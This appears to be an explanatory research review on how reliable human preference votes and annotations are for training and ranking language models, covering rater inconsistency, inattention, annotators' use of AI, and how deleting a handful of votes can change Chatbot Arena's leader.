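Neither percentage measures how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In most of the others, a person had given different scores to different answers, which is expected. The rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check in the same paper, which applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) were inconsistent.

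The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs really differed in harm, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal. The 240 "inconsistent" cases include 106 in which people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful person might.

The other three pairs give cleaner evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. In these pairs, 29.2% of people's paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average score for the first reactor prompt was 14.9 points higher than for the second, so many people may have seen a real difference between "ignoring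 alarms" and the more technical wording.

PRISM also contains true repeats, in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases, with gaps from 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They sorted the cases by reading them:

- They put 25 down to non-attitudes. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
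- They called 14 constructed preferences. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- They blamed four on confusion or inattention. One person gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- They saw one as a real but unsettled opinion, about an AI agreeing with a political statement.

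These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the sample included only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The sorting is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified every inconsistent score on a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude, but they had used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude.

A shift in scores doesn't always change a vote, either. Someone who feels generous today and adds 20 points to every score will still rank any two responses in the same order, but a shift of two points in one response's score can reverse a close comparison. These results therefore can't show how often people reverse their pairwise votes.

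### Are inconsistent people more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters at the median by consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. If careless raters really are more lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and a model trained on everyone's scores will become too permissive.

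The result depends on how one measures inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance within random groups of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the scores. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm, so a person who notices those differences gets a higher ratio than a person who gives every self-harm prompt 100.

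The ends of the scale can add to the effect. In an example with ten prompts, severity runs from 0 to 90 in steps of 10, and the five most severe prompts share a theme. A strict rater adds 30 points to each prompt and a lenient rater subtracts 30, but scores must stay between 0 and 100. The strict rater scores the theme 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient rater scores it 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Both apply a fixed rule without error, but the inconsistency ratio is about 0.12 for the strict rater and 0.48 for the lenient one, because the ceiling compresses the strict rater's scores.

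The floor at 0 has the opposite effect for a theme of mild prompts, so the overall result depends on the mix of prompts. The themes in PluriHarms mostly concern harms, so the ceiling probably has more influence. Scale limits could produce part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, though nobody knows how much. Simulating raters who differ only in strictness would give a first estimate.

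The paper's best-known figure, that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, seems to add two separate counts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored as harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, which is 18.7% of 150.

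Even the 11.3% figure is hard to generalise. The procedure removes half of the raters, not just a few bad ones, and without a comparison that removes a random half, it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Li and colleagues also built PluriHarms around borderline requests, aiming to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A small shift in the average is enough to change the verdict on such prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

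### Models as the yardstick

Some researchers estimate error without asking anyone to judge twice, by training a model and treating conflicts between its predictions and the human labels as likely mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab to do this. Cleanlab flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.8% of SHP, a Stanford dataset drawn from online forums, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer.

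Human carelessness is unlikely to vary thirteenfold between datasets. A simpler explanation is that some labels are harder to predict. A classifier that has learned nothing will disagree with about half of a balanced set of labels, however careful the people were, and the figure for SHP is close to half. Pan and colleagues also work with responses one at a time, although a poor response can win a vote against a worse one. If they handled HH-RLHF the same way, many correct votes would have been very hard to predict without the losing response.

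A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are clean either. If annotators often choose the longer response, the classifier learns to predict that choice and the program doesn't flag it. The method therefore counts unusual tastes and close comparisons as errors, and misses errors that many people share.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the votes in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight leading reward models, then had people check some of the conflicts. All eight models contradicted 7.1% of the votes, and five to seven contradicted another 18.7%, for a total of just over a quarter. The models may share faults, so they amount to fewer than eight independent opinions.

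Three annotators then judged 160 of the comparisons again. They explained their choices and could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original annotators didn't have. Some of the original votes were plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the winning response suggested asking the dog, while the losing one suggested a bed and some toys.

Yeh and colleagues examined votes that both the eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted. They traced 64% of these to mislabelling. The rest came from differences in taste or standards, or from pairs in which both responses were harmful or useless. If 64% held for every vote that all eight models contradicted, clear mistakes of this kind would make up about 4.5% of HH-RLHF. Although this estimate rests on a few dozen comparisons and leaves out mistakes that at least one model also made, it is far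 below both 39% and a quarter.

Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the disagreements among the three new annotators to mislabelling. In 37%, the annotators noticed the same strengths and faults but applied different thresholds when judging them. In 29% they cared about different qualities, and in 28% the user's question had no answer that would suit everyone. But these annotators had to explain every choice, so they probably made mistakes less often than people who vote quickly.

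## What is known about inattention among voters and annotators

Researchers can't tell from disagreement how many people vote without reading, so they also look for inattention directly. They plant questions with obvious answers, measure how long people take, and check for patterns such as always picking the response on the left. Most of this evidence comes from paid annotators, because public platforms rarely test their visitors.

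### Attention checks

An attention check is a question hidden among the real ones that anyone who reads it should get right. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 Prolific workers £8 an hour to mark errors in short AI-written hotel blurbs, plus £4.60 an hour for passing two attention checks. In one check, the blurb for a hotel in Dubai described views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, although all were native English speakers with approval rates above 90%.

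Many of the workers who failed may have been trying. The workers tended to mark too many errors, and when in-house experts reviewed a sample, they found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions, where Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the source. In an earlier dataset on the same kind of blurb, people only had to name the type of error and pass one check, and 27% to 37% of the judgements on each blurb came from people who failed. The failure rate therefore depends on how hard the task is as well as how many people are careless.

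*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 pairwise votes (15.5%) because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behavior.

Judging individuals on a small number of checks is also unreliable. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, one annotator got two of three checks right and lost the job for scoring below 80%. A careful reader who misses 5% of checks would fail that test about 14% of the time.

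Another warning sign is straight-lining, or giving the same answer to every question. If the options are in random order, an annotator who reads them will pick the same side every time in only about one in 500 sets of ten questions. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them at least $8 an hour. The researchers chose workers with a record of accuracy, but also planned to exclude anyone who straight-lined or failed the one check in each set of ten questions.

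### Speed and reading

A very fast vote can mean that one response was plainly better or that the annotator read neither. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried treating fast votes as strong preferences and found that speed was only a weak signal, possibly because some annotators are always fast and give poor labels.

Comparing long texts carefully takes minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. But a fast annotator isn't necessarily a bad one. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each rated 60 pairs of 450-word stories. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in that time would require at least 500 words a minute, about twice an ordinary pace. Yet leaving out this person's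 ratings changed the results no more than leaving out those of much slower annotators.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what annotators read by blurring the text, so that people had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. They paid 300 Prolific workers $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Three workers judged each pair.

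In 1.9% of trials, the annotator uncovered less than 10% of the words. Some of these may have been accidental clicks, since the site had no back button. If all these trials produced random votes, they would add only about one percentage point to the flip rate.

Partial reading was far more common. On average, people paused on about 55% of the words in the responses, although even a careful reader passes quickly over words such as "the". They mostly skipped the ends of responses, and they skipped more of the response they rejected. Many annotators who read the beginning could therefore miss a serious mistake in the last paragraph. The blurred text made it difficult to vote after a glance, as people can on an ordinary page, so these figures may understate how much annotators usually skip.

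### Annotators who use language models

A paid annotator can also use a language model to do the work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 Americans in July and August 2025 for a survey about drones that paid $15 an hour. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer into every open question, or admitted using AI. On the standard five-minute survey, 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants met at least one of these criteria. All had approval rates above 98%, so requiring a high approval rate did little to screen out suspected AI use. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related network addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

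These rates apply to written answers, whereas a vote is only a click. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of others, although the leading language models all got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves without much care. If annotators of AI responses do the same, they could submit a polished explanation with a random vote.

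An annotator who lets a language model choose causes a different problem, because the votes will look consistent but reflect the model's preferences instead of a person's. Attention checks may not catch this, since two of the language models that Schmidtová and colleagues tried passed a check that most of their workers failed. Response times may not reveal it either. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took longer than others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though that difference could be due to chance.

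Other estimates of AI use are rough. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written ones, which they most often recognised by style. Self-reports vary widely. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, but 34% did in an earlier online survey that Xu and Malkin cite.

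Preventing AI use doesn't guarantee careful answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used AI, while 29.4% gave useless answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they suspected nobody of using AI in a group of 50 they had asked not to, but they suspected only four people in the group they hadn't asked. Companies that collect votes face the same problem. The vendor's annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and the researchers removed people who pasted in explanations or seemed to write them with AI.

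Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can use a web browser were widely available, so their figures may now be too low. When they later tested agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to fill in surveys meant for people.

### Wu's swapped choices

Mis-clicks would matter less if people noticed them afterwards. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a method called choice blindness to test whether annotators notice when their choice is recorded wrongly. In the original 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

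Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 95%, and paid them more than the site's minimum. Each participant saw 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF and picked the better one in each. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant a single response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, this was the response the participant had rejected. It had no A or B label and the other response was no longer visible, so participants had to rely on memory.

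Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 pass (91%, 95% interval 86% to 94%). Eleven people made all 18 objections. Another nine never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end.

Wu also sorted the written reasons by which response they described, using language models as raters and checking the results by hand:

- In 69 cases (34.5%), the reason matched the response that the participant had really chosen.
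- In 42 cases (21%), it matched the swapped response. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then praised the rejected response as accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.
- In 71 cases (35.5%), it was too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it".
- The remaining 18 (9%) were the objections.

In at least a third of cases people seem to have remembered something about their choice, and only 42 reasons clearly supported the wrong response, so the 91% doesn't mean that people forgot their choice nine times in ten. But an unchallenged error stays in the data whatever the person remembers, so a company that asks for reasons and waits for annotators to object will miss many slips. It could catch more by comparing each reason with the recorded choice, though in Wu's data even a perfect comparison would have caught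 at most 87 of the 200. Reasons given after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so checking length or writing time wouldn't help identify them.

The experiment can't show how often slips occur, because Wu's software created all 200 of them. It also doesn't show that the first choices were careless, since someone can compare two responses properly and forget the details once the responses leave the screen. Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Carelessness could explain that, but so could close comparisons and mistakes in the original labels. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences partly while answering, but ordinary forgetting would produce many of the same results.

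Real slips may also be easier to notice than Wu's swaps. A person who hits the wrong button may realise it immediately, whereas Wu's participants had pressed the right one. Many professional annotation tools also keep both responses on the screen.

### How carefully Arena's visitors read

Nobody has measured how many of Arena's votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues found no studies of how the average visitor behaves and concluded they could not estimate the share of apathetic voters. Arena limits how many votes each network address can cast in a day, blocks bots and looks for users with unusual voting patterns. These filters mainly target automated voting, and a bored person can easily get past them.

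Surge AI claims in an undated essay that Arena's visitors skim for two seconds and click their favorite. The essay gives no timing data. Its main evidence is that Surge examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Surge handled ties. If every vote was a choice between two responses, coin flips would produce about 50% disagreement, so 52% would suggest either that almost nobody read the responses or that voters and Surge wanted different things. If ties counted as a separate answer, 52% is unremarkable, since two people gave different answers 56% of the time in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, which allowed ties.

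Surge also describes votes for false answers, including one for a response that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Such cases show that voters can miss errors, but someone who read every word without checking the arithmetic could have voted the same way.

Surge has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells human annotation to AI developers, who might otherwise rely on free public votes. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* lists Surge among companies whose public benchmarks help sell data and evaluation products.

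Arena argues that good evaluation should reflect a wide range of real users, not just experts. Visitors bring their own questions, so they have some reason to care about the answers. To correct for one known shortcut, judging answers by their length and formatting, the company adjusted its scores in August 2024, and the ranking changed. Such an adjustment can offset an average preference for long answers, but it can't recover the opinion of a voter who didn't read them. Arena's evaluation policy covers matters such as minimum vote counts and data sharing, but not voters' attention. Its reply to critics of how it treats different AI companies doesn't cover attention either.

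The best evidence from Arena comes from Chiang and colleagues, who asked experts to rejudge some early comparisons and look up facts. Visitors agreed with an expert 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. These figures make it unlikely that most of those visitors voted at random, but the share who did is uncertain. If careful people agree 90% of the time, 72% agreement would result from about 45% of visitors voting at random. If careful people agree only 79% of the time, 83% agreement can be explained without any random voting.

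compar:IA, a similar site run by the French Ministry of Culture, provides stronger evidence that unpaid voters respond to more than the text. From March 2026, the site sometimes saved money by reusing a model's stored answer when another visitor had recently asked the same thing. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, while a stored one typically appeared in full in 0.3 seconds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 answers that had received votes for or against them in both forms. The same text won 57% of these votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

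If the two groups of voters were otherwise alike, the way the text appeared decided at least 27% of these votes. A separate comparison, using the site's random choice between new and stored answers, gave a similar effect of 26 percentage points.

Those voters may have skimmed text that arrived all at once, but they may instead have valued the visible effort or found the text easier to follow as it unfolded, so the result doesn't prove that they failed to read. The effect was larger for long answers than for short ones, which would fit skimming, but a direct test of the link with length was inconclusive. Many of the repeated prompts were simple questions, such as the capital of France, so voters may have taken these votes less seriously than most.

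The same study gives a reason to doubt Surge's figure of two seconds. Across compar:IA, the median visitor waited 26 seconds for both answers to finish, which left much more than two seconds to look at them. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much people read during that time.

### Is inconsistency mostly inattention?

The evidence so far suggests that people who pass attention checks still disagree a great deal, so carelessness may not cause most disagreement. Participants in *STATe-of-Thoughts* passed their checks but still disagreed often. In the TikTok study, one annotator passed the checks but had an average κ of 0.13 with the others on one of the two questions. Six others got every check right in the main round, but annotators still split four to two over a comment saying that the AfD, a German party, opposes "criminal Ukrainians".

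Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who wanted to do the task well, and gave them clear guidelines, unlimited time and the chance to ask questions. The students rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities like reasoning and writing style. Their agreement (κ) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, so on some qualities they agreed less often than chance would predict.

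The mouse-tracking data also fit poorly with carelessness as the main cause of disagreement. Agreement among these annotators was low, with an α of 0.25. If random votes alone explained that figure, half of all votes would have to be random, but annotators left nearly everything unread in only 1.9% of trials. Pairs of annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who agreed (57% and 58%), but they had read more slowly and gone back and forth between the responses more often. de Langis and colleagues interpret this as a sign of indecision, which one would expect from careful people facing a close comparison.

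Ghafouri and colleagues examined large reversals in repeated answers and attributed few of them to inattention. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, inattention alone could explain the retest result only if 40% of votes were random, well above the 15.5% of judgements that the researchers discarded.

Inattention could still play a substantial role, because passing a few checks is weak evidence that an annotator is careful. An annotator who ignores a random 20% of questions will pass two checks 64% of the time. Checks also mostly catch people who read nothing and miss those who read half of each response.

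*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found signs of both ambiguity and carelessness in the labels of 165 American crowdworkers. Two workers were 10 percentage points more likely to give different answers on texts that had divided other people than on texts on which those people were unanimous. Careless clicking would not produce that pattern, because it adds at least as much disagreement on clear texts. But the crowdworkers also agreed less with the other human annotators than those annotators agreed with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. Carelessness or a weaker grasp of the instructions could explain that gap.

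## How a few votes can change a leaderboard

Even if careless votes are rare, a few of them can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 votes, all from matchups with model C. A won 700 and B won 701, so B ranks higher. Deleting two of A's losses raises its win rate to 700 out of 998, or 70.14%, which puts it ahead of B's 70.10%.

Deleting B's wins would also work, but it would take four. Each deleted loss raises A's share by about 0.07 percentage points, while each deleted win lowers B's by only about 0.03. When a model usually wins, deleting a loss changes its score more than deleting a win.

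### Why upsets count most

Statisticians measure how surprising a vote is by its residual, which is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the fitted chance of a win. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, the residual is 0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss. One loss therefore affects the score about nine times as much as one win.

The maximum likelihood fit makes each model's residuals add up to zero. If A wins 90 votes out of 100 against B, the wins contribute 90 × 0.1, or 9, and the losses contribute 10 × −0.9, or −9. If one loss is deleted, A's score has to rise to bring the sum back to zero, and the fitted gap between A and B grows from 2.20 to 2.30. Deleting one win instead lowers the gap only from 2.20 to 2.19.

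On a leaderboard with many models, each score also depends on the scores of the model's opponents. Let $r_n$ be the residual of vote $n$, and let $x_n$ be a list with 1 for the first model in that vote, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. With one model's score held fixed as the reference point, deleting the vote changes the list of scores by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx -H^{-1} x_n r_n, \qquad H = \sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,x_m x_m^{\top}$$

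Here $p_m$ is the fitted chance of a win in vote $m$, and the matrix $H$ measures how much information the votes contain about each score. A model with few votes has a score based on little information, so each vote moves that score further. A vote between two neighbors in the ranking moves their scores in opposite directions, so it can be influential even if the higher-ranked model won.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applies this formula to reversed votes as well as deleted ones. Reversing a vote models the correction of a mis-click better than deleting it does, because the voter's real choice then counts for the other side. A reversal changes the result by a full point, however likely that result was. For a model with a 90% chance of winning, reversing a loss has slightly more effect than deleting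 it (1 versus 0.9), but reversing a win has ten times the effect of deleting it (1 versus 0.1).

### Searching for the decisive votes

Trying every combination of votes would take far too long. A set of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs, and according to MIT News' *Study*, there are more than $10^{194}$ ways to remove 57 of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use a shortcut:

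1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and note which models are in the top $k$.
2. Pair each model in the top $k$ with each model outside it, and sort the pairs by score gap, smallest first.
3. For the closest pair, estimate how much each vote in the whole dataset supports the current order of the two models.
4. Delete the votes that support it most, up to a chosen share of the data.
5. Fit the scores again without those votes. If the two models have changed places, stop and report the votes. Otherwise, move on to the next pair.

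The estimate in the third step uses a method that Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. The method calculates the effect of each vote separately, then adds them up. The whole procedure takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

The last step fits the scores exactly, so every reversal that Huang and colleagues report is real. But the procedure can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse a ranking, because some votes have a large effect only in combination. The smallest number of votes needed may therefore be lower than the numbers below, which include results from two sports datasets for comparison.

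| Dataset | Source of results | Total results | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
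| Search Arena (models with web search) | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model as judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | Matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena votes cover 64 models from when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. Lower positions were just as easy to change. Deleting three surprise wins by the fifth-placed model over the leader swapped fifth and sixth place. Deleting one vote between the models in tenth and eleventh place swapped those two.

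Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched several of the same datasets with a slightly different method. They had to delete five votes to change the leader on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, where Huang and colleagues had to delete only 18. The search method or the treatment of ties may explain the difference. Changing the leader took fewer reversed votes than deleted ones, with three instead of five on Chatbot Arena and 46 instead of 92 on MT-bench.

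MT-bench's ranking is much harder to overturn than Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions may be the reason. Expertise is probably not the main factor, because MT-bench was also fairly stable when a language model did the judging, while Chatbot Arena was fragile with both human and language model judges. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top two are less likely to be close together.

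The number of models affects the percentages too. On Chatbot Arena, the average model appears in about 1,800 votes, or 3% of the total. On MT-bench, it appears in about 1,100, or a third of the total. If a platform doubled its number of models and gave each new one as many votes as the old ones had, the two decisive votes would be half as large a share of the total, even though the contest for first place hadn't changed. As a share of the average model's votes, the decisive votes are 0.1% on Chatbot Arena and 8% on MT-bench. These shares differ 75-fold, while the shares in the table differ almost 800-fold.

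### The two decisive votes

The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model, to the much weaker Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b. Huang and colleagues name another OpenAI model, GPT-4-1106-preview, as the loser in one passage, but the responses they print come from GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second and moved up to first. Huang and colleagues also rank Vicuna 43rd in one place and 22nd in another, though they rank StripedHyena 45th throughout.

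In one vote, the user asked how to make Python classes that others could install with the standard tool pip. GPT-4 gave a long guide with example code and instructions for publishing the result. Vicuna gave a shorter outline that broke off mid-sentence. In the other vote, a computer science student wanted creative ideas for challenging C++ programming projects. GPT-4 suggested writing a compiler, a file system or a physics engine. StripedHyena suggested chatbots, image recognition and other projects with no particular connection to C++.

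Huang and colleagues used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, to rate the difference between the responses in each pair on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one clearly better). It rated the pairs 4.5 and 5, and both times it picked GPT-4's response as the one a typical user would prefer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the votes were atypical.

An atypical vote may reflect a real preference rather than a mis-click. The first voter may have wanted a short answer, and the second may have liked the idea of putting AI projects on a CV. GPT-5.1's judgments are also limited evidence, because GPT-4's response came first in both comparisons and the two models come from the same company. The search favors surprising results, so most votes it finds will look odd even if nobody made a mistake. As calculated earlier, if a model has a 90% chance of winning a careful vote and 10% of votes are flipped,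 only half of its recorded losses are mistakes.

Some influential votes are ordinary. Conference slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, by Huang, Shen and colleagues, show one on a legal question. The question was about a property description that makes sense on paper but not at the site. Both models correctly called this a latent ambiguity and explained it in similar words, so a careful person could have voted for either.

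MIT News reports that many of the influential votes may have been user error. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that nobody can know what a voter was thinking, but that the voters might have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which response was better. Neither the paper nor the slides estimate how many of the influential votes were errors.

### When a tenth of the votes are random

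Huang and colleagues chose the votes that would do the most damage. Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when the bad votes fall at random. They took the same sample from Chatbot Arena, treated its ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones to imitate apathetic voters. They then followed three models of their choice:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
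|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of the votes were random (a flip rate of about 5%), one model rose five places, another fell five, and the third stayed where it was.

These results cover only three of the 64 models, and all three had few votes. Combined, they appeared in fewer than 5,750 votes, less than 10% of the sample. The average model on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 had about 43,000 votes, so the same share of random votes should now cause smaller chance movements. Where many models have similar scores, a difference of five places can also mean only a small difference in score.

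The changes don't follow a clear pattern either. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks like luck. Zhao and colleagues report one rank for each error rate, without a range from repeated simulations. They also don't show how far the same models would move if a new group of careful people voted, so it is hard to tell how much the random votes add to the ordinary uncertainty.

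In the small case with A, B and C, flipping 1% of the votes at random typically changes the difference between A's wins and B's by four or five. Because B leads by only one, A overtakes it more than a third of the time. Even if voters made no mistakes, a new set of 1,000 votes for each model would typically change the difference by about 20, so chance differences in who votes can also easily reverse the ranking.

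Random vote changes have little effect on a leaderboard as a whole. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 random votes in the Chatbot Arena sample, the order of the 64 models stayed almost the same. Even 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, lowering Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, from 1 to about 0.985.

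### Is it only a near-tie?

A skeptic could say that Huang and colleagues have only shown, in an elaborate way, that two models are nearly tied. In the small case, any two of A's 300 losses would have the same effect, which gives 44,850 possible pairs, so it would be misleading to say that two particular votes decided the ranking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive votes on a leaderboard may not be unique either, because the fit doesn't take into account what the models wrote.

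Their own results suggest that the top two models on Chatbot Arena were very close. When they deleted a random 1% of the votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials.

These figures give a rough estimate of the gap between the leaders. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of its chance variation, and deleting a random 1% of votes typically shifts the estimate by about a tenth of that. If shifts of this size changed the leader 23% of the time, the gap was about 0.07 standard errors. The trials with 0.1% deleted give about 0.06. Even if that gap were real, a new sample of the same size would put the other model first about 47% of the time, so the order of these two models was not settled, whatever the quality of the votes.

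In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials that deleted a random 1% of the votes. Huang and colleagues contrast this stability with the effect of deleting a few chosen votes. But the random test is easy to pass. A leader ahead by 0.3 standard errors, a gap far too small to be statistically significant, would have almost a 90% chance of staying first in all 100 trials.

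A near-tie between the top two models doesn't fully explain why so few votes can change first place. Huang and colleagues removed all the votes involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, which left the leader with a weaker rival. Changing first place then took 38 deletions. When they removed the second to fifth models, it took 63. Both numbers are much larger than two, but still only about 0.1% or less of the original data.

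Broderick and colleagues explain why such results are common. Whether a small share of the data can reverse a finding depends mainly on the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the size of the change needed to reverse the finding, and the noise is how much individual observations vary in their effect on it. When the ratio was low, they could reverse a result by deleting less than 1% of the data, even in simulated data that fitted their model perfectly and had no errors or outliers. A fragile result is therefore not evidence that voters made mistakes. Huang and colleagues hope to raise the ratio with better data, for example by recording how sure voters are and having mediators review votes.

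In other fields, outliers can make results even more sensitive to a few data points. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one household changed the estimated effect on business profits from −4.55 to 0.40 dollars per fortnight. A business can report enormous profits or losses, but a vote's residual is never larger than 1, so a single vote can matter this much only if the contest is close or the model has few votes.

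It would help to know whether the most influential votes have more influence than expected by chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a way to test this for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. The test splits the data into blocks, finds the most influential observations in each, and uses these to estimate how large the maximum influence normally gets. If the influence in the full data is far above that range, chance is an unlikely explanation.

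Their test doesn't cover the Bradley–Terry model, but a researcher could investigate the same question with a simulation. This would mean generating error-free votes from the fitted scores, running Huang and colleagues' search on them, and counting how many votes must be deleted to change the leader. If changing the leader on the real leaderboard took about as many deletions, its fragility would be no reason to suspect unusual votes.

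Even if a leaderboard is no more fragile than expected, its fragility matters to people who use it to choose a model. They want to know which model will do best on their own tasks, which are never a random sample of what Arena's visitors ask. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, an ICML conference talk, argues in its abstract that researchers may accept such differences if they are small and have little effect on the conclusion. If 0.1% of the votes can change which model leads, a slightly different mix of visitors or questions could also change it. People can also deliberately cast influential votes to promote a model.

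### Fragility and confidence intervals

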